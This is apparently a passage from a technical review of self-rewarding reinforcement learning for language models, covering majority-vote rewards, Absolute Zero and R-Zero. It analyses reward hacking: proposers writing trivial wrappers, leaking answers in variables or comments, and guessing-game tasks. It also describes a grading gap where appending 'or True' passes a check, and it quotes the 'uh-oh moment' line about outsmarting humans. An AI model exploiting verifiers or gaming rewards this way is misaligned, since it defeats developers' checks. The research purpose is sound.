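He and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TTRL, tested five of these rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the DAPO problems. In nearly every setting, as in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, performance rose early and then fell while the reward kept climbing. It fell most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

Their explanation is that these rewards can only sharpen preferences the model already has, so training helps when the model's confident answers are usually right. To examine this, they trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using the average log-probability reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

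How long training stayed stable also varied widely with the starting model. With majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed stable throughout. The Model Collapse Step, defined by He and colleagues, is the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match those from the answer key. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key.

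However, sharpening the answers to each question separately can't fully explain the improvement. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model on those votes. The votes stayed wrong, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC improved. This is easier to explain if, as Wilson and colleagues argue, training on one question changes the answers to others.

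### What delayed the collapse

Both groups tried to prevent the fall.

| Change | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the peak, using answers for 1% of the problems | Shafayat and colleagues | keeps nearly all of the gain |
| Take votes from the frozen starting model | Shafayat and colleagues | stable, with a similar peak |
| Train only on the easiest third of the problems | Shafayat and colleagues | no collapse in three passes |
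| Update on one question at a time instead of all 64 in the batch | He and colleagues | collapse within 20 steps |
| 32, 16 or at most 8 attempts per question | He and colleagues | collapse by step 180, by step 220, or not within one pass |
| Add a KL penalty | He and colleagues | collapse about 40 steps later |
| Combine the most stable settings | He and colleagues | collapse at about 1,000 steps |
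| Train on 128 problems or fewer | He and colleagues | stable for all 600 steps |

The result for attempts per question arises because more attempts make the vote return the same favorite answer every time, including on questions where that answer is wrong. By Wang and colleagues' formula, more attempts also make the vote more accurate wherever the model is usually right. With eight attempts, the label varies from one pass to the next, which slows the sharpening. The small updates fail because the votes come from the model as it was before the batch, and by the last of 64 updates the model has moved away from that version.

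He and colleagues conclude that the starting model, not the engineering, determines when collapse occurs. Their table of settings doesn't support this, since changing the size of the updates moved the collapse from within 20 steps to beyond the first pass. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that no setting they tried on the full problem set prevented the collapse.

Using a frozen model for the votes removes the feedback between the model and its labels, but it may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the update that training on the answer key would give. Restricting training to easy problems also limits learning, because the model already agrees with itself on most of them. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the agreement reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to learn from. However,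 vote share alone is enough to identify the easy problems, so this fix needs no answer key.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) tried another fix, which also takes votes on a reworded version of each question so that an answer that depends on the wording loses support. On three Qwen models, plain voting collapsed, while the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method. A model that answers 1 to everything would still agree with itself across both wordings, so the method makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

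The last row of the table helps to explain TTRL's success. On AIME it trained on only 30 questions. In a similar run, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model soon gave the same answer on nearly every attempt at a given question, after which the updates stopped and accuracy held. With a larger set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers vary, and giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes the easiest way to raise the reward. A loop in which the model writes its own questions never runs out of new ones, and R-Zero, a system from August 2025, labels such questions by majority vote.

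### Checking the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check to the vote by using tools, so a common wrong answer can lose its majority before training reinforces it.

He and colleagues instead had the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model wrote an expression and then, under a second prompt, judged whether it was valid. Validation accuracy rose higher than with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found invalid expressions that passed its own check, but their accuracy recovered while true accuracy kept rising.

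They class this as an external reward, but the model being trained does the grading, so the loop is self-rewarding. It probably worked because checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both.

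## Absolute Zero and tasks checked by running code (May 2025)

Running a program can correct an answer that a model consistently gets wrong, which a vote among the model's own attempts cannot do. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write small Python programs and used a Python interpreter to determine the answers. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), is a self-proposing loop with a verifier. A single model proposes and solves the tasks, and the developers supply no training questions or answers.

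Code suits this kind of loop because a model can write a program and an input, and running the program gives the correct answer. If the model wrote a word problem instead, it would also have to solve it correctly, or the solver would learn from a wrong label.

### Three tasks from one program

AZR makes each task by taking a program, an input and the program's output for that input, and hiding one of the three. One program in the paper sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the first by n, the second by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the products. For the list [1, 2, 2, 3], it returns 17.

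- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, here 17.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's suggestion, so any input that gives 17 counts. The one-item list [17] would do.
- In induction, the solver sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short message about the program, and writes a program that does the same.

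Induction needs the message because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. The proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and the message. The solver sees the first five input-output pairs, but its program must reproduce all ten, so a program that only lists the five visible answers fails.

### The buffers and the checks

AZR keeps a buffer, or growing store of past tasks, for each task type. Training proceeds as follows.

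1. Before any training, the model sees one trivial program that returns its own input, and writes tasks until each buffer holds four batches' worth.
2. To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model sees six stored tasks and instructions to write something different. To propose an induction task, it sees one stored program.
3. The interpreter checks every proposal and discards those that fail.
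4. The model solves a batch of 64 tasks of each type. If too few new proposals pass the checks, older tasks from the buffer make up the number.
5. The rewards for both roles update the shared weights. AZR compares each reward with the batch average for the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same question.

The data gate in step 3 has three parts. The program must run on its input without an error and return something. It must not use any of 15 banned Python modules or functions, such as those for random numbers, dates, threads and launching other programs. It must also be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, which the interpreter tests by running the function twice and comparing the results.

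Two runs are a weak test of determinism. A function that returned one of two values at random would pass half the time, although the ban on the random-number module removes the obvious cases. The check, as printed in the paper, also makes both calls within one Python process. Python keeps the order of a set of words fixed within a process but can change it in the next one, so a program that turns such a set into a list could pass the check with an output that no solver could predict.

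The grading code printed in the paper for abduction also has a gap. It pastes the solver's suggested input into a comparison and runs the result as Python, so an input that closed the bracket early and added "or True" would count as correct whatever the program did. Zhao and colleagues report no such case, and their full code may guard against it, but verifiers can have bugs that a solver could find during training.

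Every valid task enters the buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward, so trivial tasks can return later as examples for the proposer or as filler for the solver. The checks are still important, since *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that self-play of this kind collapsed without its data gate, whatever the reward.

### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. The model attempts each new task eight times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

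$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for proposing a task is 0.875 if one in eight attempts solves it and 0.125 if seven in eight do. A proposal that fails the checks gets −1.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true solve rate p. On average, 1 − r̄ equals 1 − p. The exception for tasks that nobody solves removes a reward of 1 that would otherwise occur with probability (1 − p)^8, and the exception for tasks that every attempt solves changes nothing, since 1 − r̄ is already zero there. The expected reward is therefore

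$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

| True solve rate p | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The proposer's reward peaks near p = 0.26, where the solver fails about three times in four. Zhao and colleagues say they aim for tasks of moderate difficulty, but the reward favors hard tasks over easy ones. A task with a 10% solve rate earns almost five times as much as one with a 90% solve rate, although the two would produce GRPO advantages of the same average size.

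The location of the peak also depends partly on the number of attempts. With n attempts, the peak is at 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.37 for four attempts and 0.17 for sixteen. A developer who used more attempts to measure difficulty more accurately would also push the proposer towards harder tasks.

It is unclear how the implementation scores tasks that all attempts or no attempts solve. The formula above gives them zero, but *CompassPlay* (2026), which reruns the AZR loop with different proposer rewards, describes a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.5, the value that Zhao and colleagues use for wrong but well-formatted responses, the peak moves to about 0.30.

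### Different tasks with the same reward

The proposer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, so the proposer can earn the same amount for tasks that the solver fails for very different reasons. In each of the invented examples below, the solver succeeds in about two of eight attempts, so the proposer earns about 0.75.

| Task | Why most attempts fail | What the solver practises |
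|---|---|---|
| Deduction on a short recursive function | the solver often loses track of the recursion | following recursion |
| Deduction on fifty lines of simple arithmetic | one slip anywhere spoils the answer | careful bookkeeping |
| Abduction where a quarter of all inputs return "True" | the solver is guessing | almost nothing |
| Induction with a misleading message | only some attempts ignore the message | distrusting messages |
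| Deduction with the answer in a comment | only some attempts notice the comment | looking for leaked answers |

All five rows can pass the checks, but only the first is clearly what the designers wanted. The second may also be useful, and the other three are degenerate or nearly so. The abduction row is the most troubling, because a guessing game with a 25% chance of success earns almost the highest expected reward available. Nothing in the paper suggests that AZR's proposer settled on guessing games, but the reward would not have discouraged it.

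Mismatched messages do occur in practice. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) includes examples of AZR-style induction tasks from a generator that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. In one, the function did not do what its message described, and the solver scored 0 out of 8. In another, the function squared its input, and the solver scored 8 out of 8. AZR would sensibly give both tasks zero reward, but it would reward a task whose mismatch confused the solver only some of the time.

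Zhao and colleagues also print a strange proposed task as an example of the model reasoning in code comments. The comments describe an elaborate puzzle in which a function rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list using zigzag patterns. The code reads only the length of the list, not its contents, so any list of twenty items gives the printed output. The last step, which the comments describe as a complex transformation, changes nothing. The program looks much harder than it is, and a solver that relies on the comments may well fail, but the paper does not give the task's solve rate.

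Over training, the proposed programs became more complex and more varied by several measures, although the reward included neither property. In induction tasks, the solver writes programs to reproduce the behaviour of the proposer's programs, so the two versions can be compared directly. The proposer's versions scored 0.27 higher on average on a measure of how hard code is to follow. This small gap suggests that some of the complexity in the proposer's programs may be unnecessary.

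While planning a task, a version of AZR built on Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". The line is worrying, but the model had been instructed to write difficult puzzles, and there is no sign that writing the line raised any reward.

### Empty wrappers, leaked answers and helpful comments

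In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues list approaches they tried and dropped, some of which are the paper's best evidence of how a proposer can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose.

The first was an attempt to make tasks harder over time by building new programs out of old ones. Half the time, the proposer had to write a program f that called one to three earlier programs g, and a filter removed any f that did not use all of them. The proposer often wrote an f that just returned the old program's result, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). Such a program passes the filter but adds no difficulty. It probably also has about the same solve rate as g, so wrapping a task that had earned a high reward would be an easy way to earn it again (the paper does not test this). Zhao and colleagues suggest running the code and penalising wrappers that change nothing, but they left that for later because the composite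 tasks had not improved on the simpler design.

The second problem was that some programs, particularly in abduction tasks, gave away the solution in variables declared outside the main function. For example, a program might set a variable called "secret" to 42, and its function might check whether the input equals that variable. If the output is "True", the solver only has to copy the number. Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to remove such variables, but performance on the self-play tasks dropped noticeably, so they put the variables back.

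The paper gives two possible reasons for the drop. The proposer is rewarded after its program has been altered, so it learns from the results of a task slightly different from the one it wrote. The solver may also reason its way to the answer even when the answer is visible, and benefit from doing so. The simplest explanation is that tasks without leaked answers are harder. That would lower scores on the self-play tasks, so the drop is weak evidence of which version trains the better model. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the comparison.

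In the third case, Zhao and colleagues removed the comments that the proposer wrote to explain what a function did, to make tasks harder for the solver. Performance fell significantly, though they again give no figures. They suspect that comments are the proposer's only way of passing hints to the solver, and that hints make some impossible tasks solvable. This is plausible, and hints would help early in training, when the solver might otherwise fail nearly everything, but comments can also give away the answer.

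The message in an induction task is an open channel of this kind, since AZR's only constraint on it is an instruction telling the proposer not to include the code. For the program that sorts and multiplies, the message in the paper describes the whole procedure, so the solver only had to translate it from English into Python. The solver got the arithmetic wrong in its reasoning and at one point suggested that the supplied outputs contained errors, but it submitted a correct program. This counted as a success because the verifier grades only the program.

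The reward limits leaks to some extent. If a leak is so obvious that all eight attempts succeed, the proposer gets no reward, and it gets little for leaks that work on most attempts. It gets a large reward only for leaks that the solver usually misses.

Among the other ideas that Zhao and colleagues abandoned, extra rewards for complex code or for code unlike the stored examples had no significant effect. Filling the first buffers with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, gave the model an early advantage on coding benchmarks, but the advantage later disappeared and the model was left worse at maths. When the proposer drew its examples mainly from recent tasks, they saw signs of collapse, so they went back to drawing evenly from the whole buffer.

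### Benchmark gains for the 7B models

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one general and one specialised in code (Coder). They tested both on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which match the three training tasks.

| Model | Curated training examples | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
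| Qwen2.5-7B after AZR | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder after AZR | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | over a million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

All scores are average accuracies in percent, and the overall score is the mean of the coding and maths averages. The Coder version scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on human-curated questions and was the best earlier model in the comparison.

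This comparison slightly overstates AZR's advantage. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model, and when AZR started from the same model, it scored 46.8, lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Models trained directly on maths problems also stayed ahead on maths. The lead comes from combining AZR with a base model already trained on a lot of code. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training, since Qwen's developers had already trained the base models on a huge body of human text and code.

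AZR's training loop starts from one trivial program, yet it brought the general base model almost exactly to the level of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen trained on over a million instruction examples. Much of the gain may be the base model learning to answer questions in the expected way, as probably happened in TTRL.

Learning the format can't be the whole explanation, though. The AceCoder models also started from the Coder version and were trained with reinforcement learning on 22,000 curated coding examples, so they had the same chance to learn how to answer. The better of the two reached 28.5% on maths, while AZR reached 39.1%. Some of the maths gain comes from a small number of questions, since AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC together have about a hundred problems and the Coder model solved 13 more of them after AZR training. But it also improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on MATH-500.

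Larger models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Coder model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human-written maths problems.

### How much the proposer's training added

For the general 7B model, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
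|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer does not see stored tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer receives no training | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Without proposer training, the model still writes tasks, and these still change as the shared weights change, but the learnability reward has no influence on them. This version gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full system, so rewarding the proposer added 1.4. Showing the proposer six stored tasks and asking for something different contributed twice as much as that reward.

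Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that proposer training may not be the most critical part for now, and guess that training one model for two roles causes interference. The table gives one score per version and no estimate of variation between runs, so even the sign of a 1.4-point effect is uncertain.

*CompassPlay* provides a partial check. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps with AZR's reward, using three random seeds, and once with solver training only.

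| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding, three benchmarks | Maths, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver training only, one run | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| AZR's proposer reward, three runs | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient-alignment reward, three runs | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The proposer reward helped with coding but not with maths. In the original ablation it helped mainly with maths, adding 2.4 points there and 0.4 on coding. These results don't contradict each other, because the base models, benchmarks and lengths of training differ. But neither experiment is much evidence that the solve-rate reward is a large part of why AZR works.

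The last row comes from the paper's own proposal. Two tasks with the same solve rate can be worth different amounts to the solver, so *CompassPlay* estimates that worth directly. It computes the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed task, and the gradient on a reference set of 32 maths problems with correct solutions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

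$$r = \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}},\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A high value means that a small training step on the task would also lower the loss on the reference problems. As before, a task earns none of this reward if every attempt solves it or none does. In principle this measure can distinguish the recursive function from the guessing game, which solve rates cannot do. The 1.5-point improvement on coding is fairly consistent across seeds, but the 2.7-point improvement on maths is about the size of the variation between runs. The method also now needs outside data, since the reference problems and their solutions are human-made. There are few of these problems and the proposer never sees them, but they define what the loop is trained to improve at.

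Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a simpler change. They worked with the AZR code on Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks when half of the attempts succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - 2\,\lvert \bar r - 0.5 \rvert$$

Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The argument for a 50% target comes from GRPO and may apply only loosely to AZR, because AZR doesn't rescale rewards within each question's attempts. Chae and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward alone is not enough.

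They also sampled 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and had models attempt each one eight times. Later tasks were harder and led to longer answers. They conclude that the proposer is the critical component because it supplies a varied and increasingly difficult curriculum. These results show that the tasks got harder, but not that this caused the improvement. The ablation in the original paper suggests that most of the improvement would have happened without training the proposer.

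Absolute Zero also measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. The trained models beat their base models when k was small. When k was large, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. So AZR seems to make a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but there is no sign that it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In the same tests, the model's output became less varied over training, and this happened more slowly when the proposer role received no updates.

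The shape of the proposer's reward may matter less than other training settings. *ANCORA* (2026) compared three proposer rewards in a similar loop with a verifier for program proofs. In single runs, training stayed stable with a reward for tasks with exactly one success and with a reward proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. With a third reward, which rises as the solve rate approaches zero, the model reached 54% on a benchmark by step 399 and then fell to 17% by step 699. In later runs with other settings, training with each of the three rewards sometimes stayed stable and sometimes collapsed, so the single runs are weak evidence for AZR's rule that unsolved tasks earn nothing.

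### Smaller attempts at the same kind of loop

Lucy Wingard and two colleagues tried to reproduce AZR in about five days as a project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They described the result on the forum LessWrong. To save time, they used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced general Python functions with one family of problems in modular arithmetic. Over 200 epochs, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points.

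This was a partial reproduction at best, and the gain is weak evidence about the effect of self-proposed tasks. The proposer's reward stayed negative until about step 180 because the model kept getting the format wrong. Whenever it did, the solver trained on a pre-generated problem instead, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on existing problems. Once the model learned the format, the proposer's reward rose only to zero, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped. Wingard thinks a longer run might have recovered.

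Wingard also mentions a finding from around the same time that Qwen models can improve even when trained on spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether the answer is right. If so, a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the tasks or the rewards were good. The team didn't have time to test another model family. The smaller gain for Llama in the original paper offers some reassurance, but it comes from only one model.

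A 2026 Stanford course project, *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, looked more closely at how such loops fail. Allen and Stäblein trained two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the number puzzle from He and colleagues' self-checking experiment. One copy proposed puzzles and the other solved them. The proposer's reward was highest when the solve rate was 40%, and a brute-force search removed puzzles with no solution.

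With large updates to the proposer, the puzzles became so easy that the solver almost always succeeded. The proposer's reward then fell to zero for every puzzle, which left no signal to make the puzzles harder again. AZR's proposer would also get zero reward for every puzzle if the solver always succeeded.

With small updates and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, the puzzles were too hard instead. On steps with any usable puzzles, the average solve rate was 17%. The training code also had a bug: it needed batches in multiples of eight and rounded down, so it discarded all the solvable puzzles whenever the proposer produced fewer than eight. The proposer received no reward on 71% of steps. The solver's accuracy still rose from 24.4% to 51.5% because half of its training problems came from a fixed set, so someone who looked only at that accuracy would have thought the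 loop was working.

After Allen and Stäblein corrected the bug, the proposer began to supply puzzles near the intended difficulty. The solver reached 45.5%, below both the version with the bug and ordinary training on the fixed set (54.7%). The curriculum gave no visible benefit when it worked as designed, but the ranking is uncertain because they tested on 50 problems with one seed, and a model this small may be unusually fragile.

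Part of the reason may be that a well-formed Countdown puzzle can have no solution, whereas a Python program that runs always has an output. After fine-tuning on about 400,000 example puzzles, the proposer got the format right nearly every time, but only about 20% of its puzzles were solvable. Brute-force search could at least identify the unsolvable ones. Loops without a code executor, such as R-Zero, work on ordinary maths questions, for which no such search exists.

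## R-Zero and the spread of invalid questions (August 2025 onwards)

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) describes a system that proposes its own ordinary maths questions and takes the answers from a vote among the solver's attempts. It needs no existing training questions, answers or code executor, and it raised the maths scores of all four models tested. The scores began to fall after a few rounds. Later work traced much of the decline to the questions, many of which were invalid, meaning they had no single correct answer.

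### How R-Zero writes and labels its questions

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model. One becomes the proposer, called the Challenger in the paper, and the other becomes the solver. Each round trains both copies in turn, keeping one frozen while the other trains.

1. The proposer writes maths questions, under instructions to invent competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
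2. The solver attempts each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the majority-vote label, and p̂ is the share of attempts that gave it.
3. GRPO updates the proposer for five steps, with a reward that is highest when half the attempts agree.
4. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions. A data gate keeps those on which three to seven of the ten attempts gave the majority answer.
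5. GRPO trains the solver for 15 steps on the remaining questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The proposer's reward for a well-formatted question is

$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big| - \frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

where B is the number of questions in the batch and C is the cluster of similar questions that this one belongs to. Similarity here means BLEU, a measure of word overlap that researchers first used to score translations. If a tenth of the batch has nearly the same wording, each of those questions loses 0.1.

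The formula resembles the reward that Chae and colleagues tried in the Absolute Zero loop, but p̂ means something different. Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter to determine which attempts succeeded, whereas p̂ in R-Zero is the share of attempts that agree with a label produced from those same attempts.

Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best policy for its reward. The bound is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂), so it peaks at one half. But the best policy for this reward always gives the label, so the argument shows that the solver has a lot to learn from the question, not that what it learns is correct.

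### Gains, and labels that got worse each round

The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks after three rounds. In the "untrained proposer" column, the solver trained on questions from a proposer that had received no updates. OctoThinker is a series of models built by continuing the training of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
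| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The abstract reports a 6.49-point gain for Qwen3-4B, while this table implies 7.36. Either gain is large for a loop with no outside answers. The same model scored about 50.6 after training on a human-labelled maths dataset, so R-Zero came close to matching ordinary training on verified answers. Scores also rose on three benchmarks outside maths.

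Other researchers who reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B found smaller gains, of 2.3 and 2.9 points, partly because they measured a higher starting score for the same base model. On Qwen3-8B, one of the reruns produced a larger gain than the original, 8.8 points against 5.1. The starting scores probably vary because a base model's accuracy depends a lot on how the test extracts its answers.

Huang and colleagues also checked the labels by having GPT-4o answer a sample of 200 filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and treating its answers as correct. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Agreement was lower in a four-round check against Google's Gemini, which also covered a variant in which a single model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero.

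| Round | Maths score, two models | Label accuracy, two models | Maths score, one shared model | Label accuracy, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With two models, the score rose for three rounds and then dropped, whereas with one shared model it peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model answering its own questions is overconfident because the same biases shape its questions and its answers.

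Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were still right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy was below 50%. No single accuracy threshold predicts the decline in both models. But a small model may tolerate less noise than a large one, so bad labels could still be the main cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also amplify a model's biases and narrow its output.

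R-Zero also concluded that its questions were getting harder. The first-round solver's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's. Harder questions would cause such a drop, but so would questions with no right answer, because GPT-4o answers those too and the solver has no reason to give the same answer. The measured label accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two causes either.

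### A question with two defensible readings

Suppose the proposer generates the question "How many multiples of 5 are there between 10 and 50?" The answer is 9 if the endpoints count and 7 if they don't. The solver never gets the arithmetic wrong, but it includes the endpoints in half of its attempts and excludes them in the rest.

If the ten attempts split five and five, p̂ is exactly one half, so the question gets the maximum reward, minus any penalty for repetition, and passes the filter. The label is then whichever answer the code picks in a tie. The split varies between sets of ten attempts, but the averages follow from the binomial distribution. The table compares this question with two valid ones, assuming that the wrong answers to each valid question are all different.

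| Question | Average reward before the repetition penalty | Chance of passing the filter | Label if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, each taken half the time | 0.75 | 89% | a coin toss between 7 and 9 |
| Valid and hard: the solver is right half the time | 0.75 | 89% | correct |
| Valid and easy: the solver is right nine times in ten | 0.20 | 7% | correct |

The ambiguous question and the hard one get the same reward and pass the filter equally often. The ambiguous question also does much better than the easy one, even though the easy one would have had a correct label. An ambiguous question may well be easier to write than a hard one, since leaving out a condition is enough to make a question ambiguous.

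In training, the solver earns 1 for one reading and 0 for the other, although both are reasonable. Its attempts are nearly evenly split, so the GRPO update from this question is also close to the largest possible. If many such questions have random labels, their effects may mostly cancel, as Wilson and colleagues found for random errors in the rewards. If the labels favour one reading, the solver learns to use it, and questions that depend on the meaning of "between" stop splitting its attempts. The proposer then earns more by finding a different ambiguity. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but it would explain why the share of invalid questions might grow.

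Huang and colleagues expected the filter to help with such questions because, they say, very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The filter discards any question on which fewer than three attempts agree. It probably catches questions with missing information, because each attempt invents a different value for the missing number. It fails to catch questions with two or three natural readings, because each reading gets enough votes. When they removed the filter, the average outside maths fell from 31.2 to 26.7 and the maths average from 49.1 to 47.4, so the filter helped overall. Their experiment doesn't show whether it helped by removing bad questions or by removing questions that were too easy.

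### What happened to the questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on R-Zero, reran it on Qwen3-4B. They gave 200 of the proposer's questions from each round to GPT-5.6-Sol, a far stronger model from OpenAI, which tried to solve each one and judged whether it was valid.

In the first round, 76.5% of the questions were valid. By the fifth, 39.5% were. Among the questions that survived the filter in the fifth round, only 27.64% were valid, so the filter made the training data worse in this respect. The size of the effect follows from the ratio of invalid to valid questions, which was 60.5 to 39.5 before the filter and 72.36 to 27.64 after it:

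$$\frac{72.36/27.64}{60.5/39.5} \approx 1.7$$

An invalid question was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The 27.64% figure matches 34 valid questions out of 123 that passed. If those are the counts, the filter passed 74% of the invalid questions and 43% of the valid ones.

Contradictions were more common than ambiguity. Li and colleagues later had GPT-5.6-Sol label a larger sample of the solver's training data from all five rounds, and it labelled 1,317 of the 2,240 questions invalid. Of these, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked information. Contradictory questions can split the solver's attempts much as ambiguous ones do. If a triangle's stated sides and angles don't fit together, a solver that has to give a number will ignore one of the conditions, and different attempts may ignore different ones.

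To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The first set also contained 507 invalid questions, and the second contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. Training on the unrepaired set raised the model's score only from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

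This is the best evidence that invalid questions cause some of the damage rather than just accompany it. But a much stronger model repaired the questions, and it may have made them clearer or more instructive as well as valid. A third set with the 507 questions deleted would show how much of the 3.4-point difference comes from removing bad questions and how much from adding good ones.

The questions also became more repetitive. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to group 200 questions from the filtered round-five data by type, counting two questions as the same type if they had essentially the same setup and asked for the same kind of result. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. In a separate count, the five largest types grew from 17% of the training data in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

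R-Zero's repetition penalty should have prevented this, but it compares wording. The largest type ended up in 22 BLEU clusters because the proposer had changed the phrasing, notation or numbers. If a type filled a quarter of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.25 if they were all in one cluster, but only about 0.01 if they were spread evenly over 22. The penalty is fairly weak even when it works, since a question that splits the attempts evenly would still keep a reward of 0.75 after losing 0.25.

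The rerun reached its highest score, 49.10, in round three. By round ten it had fallen to 34.60, 11.57 points below the model's score before any training. In that round, 49% of the proposer's questions were valid, somewhat more than in round five, but the solver's majority answer was correct for only 2.06% of the valid ones. Attempts that gave no answer counted as wrong. The solver could still answer a third of the benchmark questions, so the loop had moved towards questions that this solver could not answer. It was rewarding wrong answers wherever enough attempts agreed on them.

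### R-Quest: training the solver to reject bad questions

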